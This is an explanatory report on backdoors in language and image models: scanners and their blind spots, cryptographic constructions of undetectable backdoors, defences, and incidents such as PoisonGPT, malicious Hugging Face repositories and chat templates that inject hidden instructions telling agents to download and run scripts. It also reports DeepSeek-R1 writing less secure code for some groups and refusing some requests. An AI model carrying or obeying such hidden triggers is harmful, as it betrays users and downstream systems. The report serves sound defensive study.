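All these scans compare the model with itself, looking for a trigger $\tau$ that makes $p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus\tau)$ very different from $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is an ordinary input and $y$ the output. A generator that adds a faint pattern to every golf ball passes this comparison because "golf ball" is an ordinary prompt, and adding a strange word or pattern to it has no notable effect. The pictures vary normally with the wording, and the attention maps stay separate because the model is drawing what the user asked for.

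The attacker has changed $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ itself, so the examiner needs to compare the model's outputs with an outside reference, such as real photographs of golf balls or pictures from another generator. A search for triggers could also miss language models that insert a sentence into answers on unrelated subjects.

### Checking the data and the systems built on it

A team that has only the generated data can still average the pictures in each category and compare each average with real pictures, check labels, look for repeated text and run existing detectors of poisoned examples. It could also train a small classifier for each category to tell generated pictures from real ones. Generated pictures usually differ somewhat from real ones, so a classifier's success in one category means little by itself. If generated golf balls were much easier to tell from real ones than generated churches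 or trucks were, the team should check which features the golf ball classifier uses.

If the payload appears in one answer in 1,000, a reader inspecting answers at random needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The reader then has to recognise it, which can be hard when the attacker has written the surrounding sentences well, as the perplexity filter for poisoned text showed.

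The team can also train two versions of its own model, one with the generated data and one without, and run trigger inversion on both. This is practical again because a finished classifier has a short list of labels. For each category, the team can search for the smallest change that makes the model assign any picture to it. A weakness that comes from the team's own photographs should appear in both versions, so comparing them would remove some of the false alarms that troubled TrojAI. A category that becomes easy to reach only after training on the generated pictures is suspicious. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Comparing accuracy on ordinary examples won't reveal the backdoor, since the infected golf-ball classifiers scored slightly better than the clean one.

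The search has to include patterns that cover the whole picture, because Neural Cleanse missed those in the golf-ball experiments. A recovered pattern can also be hard to interpret. In a 2024 competition, one TrojAI group used image generators to turn recovered triggers into clearer pictures, then asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time and a fork 85%, but wood grain only 5%.

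Finally, the team can test the whole system with any candidate triggers the scans found. A candidate that has little visible effect in a chat window may make an agent open a network connection, and part of a trigger may be enough. The team should therefore put the candidates into user messages, files, web pages and tool results, run the agent in a sandbox, and record every command it issues. This would also catch payloads that the Microsoft scanner's final tests don't measure, if the scan has recovered enough of the trigger to set them off.

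## Why a clean scan is not proof

The detection rates in the previous section mostly come from models that researchers backdoored themselves, and a real attacker may use different methods. Cryptographers have also proved that for some kinds of model, no practical scan can find the backdoor.

### Detectors tested on unfamiliar backdoors

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, planted backdoors in text classifiers and varied how intensively they trained the models on the poisoned examples. They trained some models with default settings, like those in standard benchmarks, and others more lightly or more heavily. The backdoors worked in all three groups. On RoBERTa-Base, an older language model, the average attack success rate was between 74% and 100%, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

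The researchers tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for the trigger, and the third, a classifier, examines statistics of a model's weights. The table gives the share of backdoored models each one found.

| Model and task | Detector | Default training | Lighter training | Heavier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base, hate speech | DBS | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Electra-Base, hate speech | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
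| Electra-Base, hate speech | Weight classifier | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, hate speech | DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large, hate speech | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large, hate speech | Weight classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), film reviews | Weight classifier | 77% | 17% | 7% |

On RoBERTa-Base, the researchers compared 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Lighter training made the backdoor harder to find in 12 of them, and so did heavier training. But when the trigger for a hate-speech classifier was a single rare word, the detector DBS found most of the backdoors however lightly or heavily the model was trained, because such a word is easy to recover.

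The weight classifier had learned from 100 models trained with typical benchmark settings, and the heavily trained models did not resemble any of them. Yan and colleagues suggest adding more varied models to the reference set. That should help against this change, but an attacker could look for a different one.

Benchmarks can be less varied than they seem. One TrojAI collection has 420 language models and 197 trigger phrases, but its builders drew the training settings from the usual ranges, which people tend to choose to make training fast and the backdoor strong. An attacker needs to train the model only once and may accept a somewhat weaker backdoor if it is harder to find.

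A scanner's results may not carry over to new models even when nobody is trying to evade it. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models in one TrojAI round, but almost none of the backdoored film-review classifiers that Yan and colleagues trained with default settings.

The study covers only classification tasks and models with up to a billion parameters, and it gives no false alarm rates for the new models. It didn't test BAIT or Microsoft's scanner, so it doesn't show how much they depend on typical training.

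### A definition of undetectable

A better detector might find all of these backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could defeat every possible detector. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in it, then sells applicants tiny changes that guarantee approval, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

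Let $h$ be a classifier from an honest training procedure. The attacker's procedure produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $T=1$ means that the test raises an alarm and $\lambda$ is a security parameter, such as the length of the key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for every fixed $c$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, so an examiner with unlimited time might still succeed.

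The first probability is the scanner's detection rate and the second is its false alarm rate, so the definition requires the two rates to be almost equal. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would also flag about 1% of backdoored ones, which is no better than picking models at random.

The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the examiner can only send inputs to the model and read the answers. In the white-box version, the examiner also has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the white-box guarantee as strictly stronger, because an examiner with the weights can also run every black-box test.

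### Triggers that nobody can forge

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another as a signature, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The model contains only the public key, so inspecting the model doesn't reveal the secret key.

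Trigger inversion can't work against this backdoor, because finding a trigger would mean forging a signature. Suppose a random string has a $2^{-128}$ chance of being valid. An examiner who tried a billion strings a second would need about $10^{22}$ years on average to find one. Because the signature scheme is secure, no known cleverer search is practical either.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every procedure for training classifiers has a black-box undetectable backdoor of this kind. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message. An examiner who found a triggered input therefore couldn't use it to generate more examples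 for training a probe.

An examiner with the weights may notice the signature check, which the construction doesn't hide, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. The paper proves that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but has weights that don't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer would probably notice that such a model learns nothing, so the threat to people who fine-tune for a new task is weaker than the theorem suggests.

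### Backdoors hidden from someone who has the weights

For the white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler type of model, random Fourier features. It is a network with one hidden layer,

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random and leaves them fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$.

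The attacker follows this procedure but draws the $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution. The attacker has a secret vector $k$ for which $g_i\cdot k$ is always close to one half plus a whole number. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(u+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi u)$, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. Distinguishing these $g_i$ from ordinary random vectors would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

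The company could prove to a client that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, because it tampered only with the random numbers. The drawback for the company is that the same key $k$ works on every input, so a customer who compares an application before and after the change learns $k$.

The paper outlines a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. The construction's security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements.

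Today's generators have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training.

### Extensions to other models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box result to networks of any depth, provided that honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The kind they assume guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

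One backdoor opens with a secret password of $\lambda$ bits. The model doesn't store the password, only a string of $2\lambda$ bits that a pseudorandom generator computes from it. If that string were replaced with a truly random one, almost certainly no password would open the backdoor, because at most $2^\lambda$ of the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings come from a password. The model would then behave exactly like one without a backdoor, and obfuscation would make the two look alike. Nobody can efficiently tell a pseudorandom string from a random one, so the model with the working password also looks like the one without a backdoor.

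To backdoor a language model, the attacker must also hide the password in an ordinary prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume this can be done with a steganographic function, which conceals one message inside another. When the password is present, a second, malicious language model answers instead of the first. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and obfuscation of this kind is still too slow for practical use. An obfuscated model would also stand out as long as other publishers release ordinary weights.

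Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, give a white-box guarantee of undetectability for backdoors in deep, pre-trained image classifiers. Their theorem compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. In their experiments, the attack lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 percentage points, which could have made someone who knew the original's accuracy suspicious.

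| Result | Models covered | What the examiner can see | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
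| Kalavasis and colleagues, networks | Networks that developers obfuscate | Weights | One-way functions and the obfuscation method exist |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | Language models that developers obfuscate | Weights | As above, plus a steganographic function |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with a noisy version | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

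None of these white-box theorems covers a diffusion or language model trained in the usual way and released as ordinary weights. No one has proved whether an attacker can hide a backdoor in such a model from every efficient examiner.

The theorems also have little bearing on the backdoors that attackers are most likely to plant. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect data poisoning to usually leave detectable traces, and the Microsoft scanner found most of the backdoors in its test. The theory rules out a scanner that works on every model, but a scanner can still be useful against common attacks.

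### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues considered a form of randomised smoothing, a method some operators use with purifiers, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. This makes a backdoor harmless if its triggers change the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use triggers that make larger changes, and adding more noise makes ordinary answers worse.

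Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program calculate

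$$(x+u)+(y-u).$$

This takes three calls to $P$. If the errors are independent, all three are correct with probability $0.85^3$, or 61%. Repeating the calculation 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer gives the right result about 99% of the time.

An attacker gains nothing by making $P$ fail on one particular sum, because the user never asks for that sum directly. Averaging over noisy copies lacks this protection because all its queries are close to the original input. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all inputs in that region without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

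Goldwasser and colleagues require the defence to produce nearly the same result whatever accurate model the attacker supplies, so the attacker's choices no longer matter. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample, but has to assume that the correct answers follow a particular kind of rule.

In the simplest case, the correct answer is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with that input, queries the model at those points, and extends the straight line through the two answers. Repeating this and taking the median removes occasional bad answers. The defender needs no trusted data, but the guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of $20n$. When $n$ is 1,000, the model would have to be accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most points to guarantee an error of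 at most one unit. For polynomials, errors can grow much faster.

Another result covers yes-or-no questions about lists of $n$ values that are each $+1$ or $-1$, with every list equally likely. The correct answer must be close to a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values, each with a weight of at least a threshold $\tau$. Even a backdoored model must use the same parities to be accurate. The defender identifies them by querying the model, then replaces its weights for them with new estimates from trusted data. The theorem requires a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$, or about 0.0003 for a threshold of 0.1.

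No such method can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the model about some inputs reveals nothing about the others, and cleaning it takes about as much data as training a new one. The guarantees also don't apply to generators. They require inputs to be evenly distributed over all possible inputs, which photographs and prompts aren't, and a request for a picture has no single correct answer to reconstruct. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence for real systems.

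Earlier experiments with agents showed that clean fine-tuning also removes some backdoors without anyone having to find them first, but it is not guaranteed to work. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers, the attack success rate fell much more in some cases than in others.

### What a flag and a clean result mean

Scan results are easy to misread even when the scanner has a known, reliable detection rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Scanning a million models would give these results.

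| Invented example | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All models | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$\frac{90}{10{,}089}\approx 0.9\%,$$

or about 1 in 112. For a model that passes, it is

$$\frac{10}{989{,}911}\approx 0.001\%,$$

or about 1 in 99,000.

A flag thus makes a backdoor about 90 times as likely as before, but more than 99% of flagged models are clean. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability rises to about 45%, provided the scanners' errors are independent. Two scanners that search for triggers in similar ways may both mistake the same harmless phrase for a trigger, so the real probability could be much lower.

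A clean result makes a backdoor about ten times less likely, but most of the reassurance comes from assuming that backdoors are rare. If one in ten models from a source has a backdoor, a model from that source that scans clean still has about a 1 in 90 chance of having one. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of published models with backdoors, so users have to guess it.

The detection rate is also uncertain, because it depends on how the attacker trained the model. If the scanner detected only 15% of an attacker's models, as can happen with the unfamiliar training settings above, a clean result would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11,600. If the backdoor were undetectable, the scanner would flag backdoored and clean models at the same 1% rate, so a clean result would not change the probability.

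Some real backdoors may be detectable and others undetectable. If 10 of the 100 backdoored models in the table were undetectable, a scanner that caught all of the other 90 would still pass about 10 backdoored models, as many as the original scanner missed.

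## Deciding whether to trust a third-party model

Nobody has counted the backdoors in published models, but in most public incidents so far, the attacker packaged malware or hidden instructions with a model and did not change its weights.

### PoisonGPT

The best-known case of tampering with a published model's weights is *PoisonGPT* (2023). Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a large public hub for models, under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI".

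Their editing method, ROME, treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer's weight matrix $W$ turns a list of numbers $k$, which stands for a subject, into a list $Wk$, which holds what the model recalls about it. To make the subject $k^*$ produce a new result $v^*$, the attacker replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + (v^*-Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*},$$

where $C$ summarises the $k$'s that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other subject $k$, the result shifts in proportion to $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k$, which is close to zero if the two subjects are unrelated. The edit therefore hardly affects the model's other answers.

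Huynh and Hardouin found that the original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because nobody would expect such a benchmark to reveal a false fact about space travel. A test of historical knowledge might have caught the edit.

PoisonGPT fits the definition of a backdoor triggered by a topic, but it was a demonstration. The model's page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, though it didn't mention the false answer. Users downloaded the model over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and Huynh thought most of them knew about the tampering. The two researchers worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from. Vice's *Researchers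 Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project a proof of concept and a promotional stunt. Security companies still cite it as more than a demonstration. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, which promotes a security platform, uses it as the example of an attack that "has already happened in the wild".

### Malicious files on model hubs

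A model's popularity on a hub is poor evidence that it is safe. In spring 2026, an attacker copied the description of a new OpenAI model almost word for word on Hugging Face and told visitors to run a start-up script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the copy reached the top of the hub's trending list within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The attacker may have inflated both numbers.

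A campaign that began in September 2026 used malicious Hugging Face repositories that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known language model. The company Pluto Security found 31 of them, published by seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian). The attack relied on a setting that lets a publisher supply Python code with a model. The code ran before any model loaded, so the attack didn't need one. The most popular repository, with 28,412 downloads, contained only a script that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's server. Hugging Face's scanners searched for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed the script. After Hugging Face deleted the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received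 about $5,000.

Other attackers hide instructions in the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. All five were in GGUF, a format that people often use to run models on their own computers. In three of them, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template add a fake system instruction that the user never saw. The instruction told any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

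This attack has a trigger and a payload, like a backdoor, but leaves the weights untouched. It amounts to a prompt injection that arrives with the model. This helps the defender, who can read the template and check it for strange instructions. The defender has to check the downloaded file, though, because Pillar Security (2025), which sells AI security products, showed that an attacker could make the hub display a clean template while the file contained a malicious one. Hugging Face and the software company LM Studio did not class this as a flaw in their platforms and left the vetting to users.

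The other two models had a Windows trojan attached after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software does not read. The uploader later rewrote the models' templates so that each answer began with a command for the user to run, which would unpack the trojan. Someone who had read the template on the first day and then accepted an update would have missed the change. Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads, according to the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026).

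Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000. This rate doesn't measure the share of dangerous models, because Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes but not for backdoors in the weights. The article also promotes its author's free scanning tool.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows a behaviour that looks more like a backdoor in the weights. CrowdStrike (2025), a security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks, each paired with 121 descriptions of who the code was for. It ran each combination five times and had another language model grade the 30,250 answers for security. With no description, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the description said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

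CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. It is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Each description produced 250 answers, so if both figures come from 250 independent answers, the difference in standard errors is

$$\frac{0.272-0.19}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.272\times 0.728}{250}+\dfrac{0.19\times 0.81}{250}}}\approx 2.2 .$$

This result would be fairly convincing if it came from a single comparison, but among 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two increases at least this large. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made code significantly less secure. A pattern across many descriptions is better evidence than one figure, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the other figures. The Tibet comparison also changes both the location and the kind of program, and industrial control systems may be harder to write securely.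 A fairer baseline would be an industrial control system somewhere else.

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then declined the request in its final answer. The researchers ran the raw weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

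Nobody has shown that DeepSeek planted the insecure code. CrowdStrike considers that unlikely and suggests the model learned the behavior by accident. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold official values, and training a model to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to be sure. VentureBeat went much further and wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" regulatory compliance. CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks and advertises a product beneath its findings, so independent replication would be valuable.

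A bank in Tibet would get the insecure code whether or not anyone intended it, so the practical advice either way is to test the model on the work it will do. Whether it was intended matters for the wider question of trust, because a publisher who planted one hidden behaviour may well have planted others.

### No confirmed spread so far

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a backdoor spreading from a deployed generator to a downstream model. *PoisonGPT* (September 2025), from the security vendor Barracuda, stated that no attacker was known to have released a poisoned model to the public. The hub attacks of 2026 changed scripts, templates or unused parts of files.

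CrowdStrike's tests include a possible exception. DeepSeek had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and this distilled model often showed even stronger biases than R1. If it learned them from the answers, a trigger-dependent behaviour spread from one released model to another through synthetic text. Confirming this would require running the same tests on the Llama model before this training, and CrowdStrike doesn't identify any of its comparison models as that one. Even if the spread were confirmed, the behaviour would still be unexplained and not known to be a backdoor.

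The lack of known backdoor cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Hub scanners mostly search for malicious code, and PoisonGPT became public because its makers announced it. Banerjee argues that victims of sabotage in general are reluctant to admit it, attackers have no reason to advertise it, and the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about. On the other hand, a criminal can earn money from a cryptocurrency miner within minutes, whereas a backdoor pays only if somebody builds something valuable on the model. That may be why most known attacks use ordinary malware. This delay would be less likely to deter a government that could wait.

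Cost is not much of an obstacle to poisoning a model. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* described another demonstration, in which Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep fine-tuned an open-weight model to write exploitable code. It took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100.

### What a signature, a file format and a list of ingredients prove

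A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file hasn't changed since. The makers of PoisonGPT could have validly signed their model under the misspelt name, so a user should get the publisher's exact name and key from somewhere other than the download page. Thieves can also use an honest publisher's credentials. In June 2026, attackers hijacked the publishing credentials for a set of software packages and released malicious versions of 32 of them with genuine integrity signatures, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. These packages were ordinary software, but a model publisher could lose its credentials in the same way.

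A safe file format keeps executable code out of the file that stores the weights. Many older models use Pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. In February 2025, ReversingLabs, a software-security company, found two Pickle-based models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the hub's scanner had not flagged. CNCF's *nullifAI* explains that the code could run even though the files were broken. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them, and the scanner's developers improved it. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by storing only numbers. Its loader also rejects files with spare bytes, which would have stopped the hidden trojan that Düzgün found.

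A model download can also include chat templates and scripts in files separate from the weights, and the software that loads the model can have flaws. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) describes one in Transformers, a popular library for loading models. Malicious code placed in a model's configuration file would run even if the user had followed the official advice to switch off code from the publisher. A safetensors file can also hold a backdoor as easily as a Pickle file can.

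A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, the datasets and the software. After news of an attack, a company can use it to find every product that contains the affected part. But the publisher writes the list, and a dishonest publisher can leave things out. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, call backdoors nearly invisible to such lists and to code review. (They work for Trend Micro, another security vendor.)

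Repeating the training and comparing the weights rarely works as a check, according to Huynh and Hardouin, because small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights. Few people could afford to retrain a large model anyway. Their company's answer was a cryptographic certificate that ties the weights to particular data and code. This would prove more than a list of the data and code, but it would not show that the data were free of poison or that nobody had tampered with the random numbers, as happens in the loan-approval example of Goldwasser and colleagues.

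### What an outside evaluation covers

An outside evaluator has no stake in the model's reputation, but its results apply only to the behaviour it tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. According to VentureBeat's summary, CAISI found that DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking. This kind of test measures how often an agent obeys injected instructions, which is useful to anyone choosing a model for an agent. It doesn't test for hidden triggers, so a model could do well or badly on it whether or not it has a backdoor.

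The results also apply only to the version tested. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor for image models that activates only if the user adapts the model with prompt learning and the attacker's trigger then appears. Prompt learning is a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the input. Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time in one test, the same as in a clean model. Afterwards, it worked nearly 99% of the time on standard tests. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, failed to flag any of the six poisoned models because they examined them while the backdoor was still inactive.

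The attacker has to guess roughly what the user will build. In one case where the attacker prepared with very different data, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless for its real task, and the user would have noticed. An evaluator would also have had a better chance of detecting the backdoor by testing the finished system instead of the downloaded model.

These assurances each rule out particular kinds of attack, but none shows that the publisher trained the model honestly. So users have to rely partly on what they know about the publisher and what it would lose if someone found a backdoor.

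### Open weights or a hosted service

With open weights, a team can record a model's hash and keep using exactly the same file for years. The team's tests then stay valid as long as nothing else in the system changes. The team can also scan the weights and run the model on a machine without a network connection. Outsiders can examine the same file, and if someone finds a trigger, everyone with a copy can test for it.

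Anyone can alter open weights and publish the result, as PoisonGPT and Paxton-Fear's experiment showed, so the original publisher's copy is safer than a stranger's improved version. Open weights also let a team scan for backdoors, but the team gains little from this if it never runs a scan. Microsoft recommends treating its backdoor scanner as one part of a wider defence.

A hosted provider runs the model on its own computers and sends back only the output. Its customers don't load any model files, which removes the risk from scripts, templates and Pickle files on their machines. They also usually have a contract with a named company that has a reputation to protect. If the provider discovers a backdoor, it can withdraw the model for everyone at once, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

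A customer who uses a hosted model has to trust the provider almost completely, because most backdoor scanners need the weights or at least the next-token probabilities. The provider may also replace the model, round its weights or change the surrounding software without telling anyone, and the customer's earlier tests would then describe a model that is no longer in use. A contract can require fixed versions and notice of changes, but the customer cannot directly check that the provider complies.

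A customer can send the same prompts every week and compare the answers, but small changes take many answers to detect. Suppose an update raised the share of insecure programs from 19% to 27.2%, the two figures in CrowdStrike's report. To have an 80% chance of noticing at the usual 5% significance level, the customer would need about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.19\times0.81+0.272\times0.728)}{(0.272-0.19)^2}\approx 410$$

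programs from each version, and a reliable way to grade them. A backdoor with a rare trigger would escape this comparison altogether.

Accountability also has limits, because a customer seeking compensation has to show that the provider's model caused the harm. That requires records of the prompts, the answers and the reported model version.

Some companies host open-weight models that others have trained. The customer can scan only the public file and can't confirm that the host runs that file at the same precision and with the same template. Open weights offer more evidence to a team with the skill to test a model and the discipline to freeze it. A small team that would skip the testing is probably better off with an established provider, as long as the team limits what the model's output can do.

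### Rules and official guidance

In the United States, the main documents are voluntary. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, published in March 2025, defines the attacks and describes possible defences. CAISI's evaluations inform buyers and the government but don't certify a model as free of backdoors.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components). The company that puts the high-risk system on the market is responsible for meeting this requirement. If it builds a hiring tool on someone else's generative model, it can't rely solely on the model's publisher to deal with poisoning.

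These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The words "where appropriate" also leave unclear how much testing a company must do, and no existing test would settle the matter.

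Government agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025. They advise developers to record where their data came from, use hashes to check that the data have not changed, and sign approved revisions. These steps would help against an attacker who buys an expired web domain and replaces the pictures on it, but they would not help against a generator that marks every golf ball, because the marks are in the pictures from the start and the hashes therefore match.

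### Matching controls to routes

The right controls depend on how a backdoor could reach the system. For coding agents, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns about poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models, so a team that starts from clean weights still has to examine its training data.

A team that buys a finished classifier may not know whether it was trained on generated text. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, presents tests for this that need no information from the seller. One test, using 200 random queries, was about 87% accurate at determining whether a classifier had been trained on synthetic text. A positive result gives the buyer a reason to ask the seller where the text came from, but it doesn't identify the generator or show that the generator had a backdoor.

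| Route | Control | Evidence for it | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output used at run time | Sandbox and narrow permissions | Limits what any payload can do, but the *Kerkoporta* experiments did not measure how much harm it would prevent | Harmful actions within the permissions |
| Output used at run time | Security scan of generated code, and approval of each tool call before it runs | Checks of the task alone miss payloads that leave the task intact | Unfamiliar security holes and careless approval |
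| Output used as training data | Check that labels match the pictures | One image model accepted 0.5% of pictures with a plain patch, but 97.2% of Eidolon's | Correctly labelled pictures with a faint mark, and patches designed to pass |
| Output used as training data | Compare with real data, and train a second model without the generated data | Sound in principle, but untested against these attacks | Varying marks and slight bias in text |
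| Output used as training data | Audit bought models for synthetic text | About 87% accuracy for classifiers in the tests by Wu and colleagues | Does not show whether the generator had a backdoor |
| Weights reused | Confirm the publisher and hash, use a safe format, read the template and refuse code from the publisher | Addresses the methods used in the hub attacks of 2026 | Dishonest publishers, stolen credentials and flaws in loading software |
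| Weights reused | Scan the weights, and test again after every change | Microsoft's scanner found 41 of 47 test backdoors, but two older detectors missed all six BadBone models | Varied payloads, unusual training and undetectable backdoors |
| Weights reused | Fine-tune on clean data | Cut the ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs on one agent | Backdoors prepared to survive, one of which kept an ASR of 76% |
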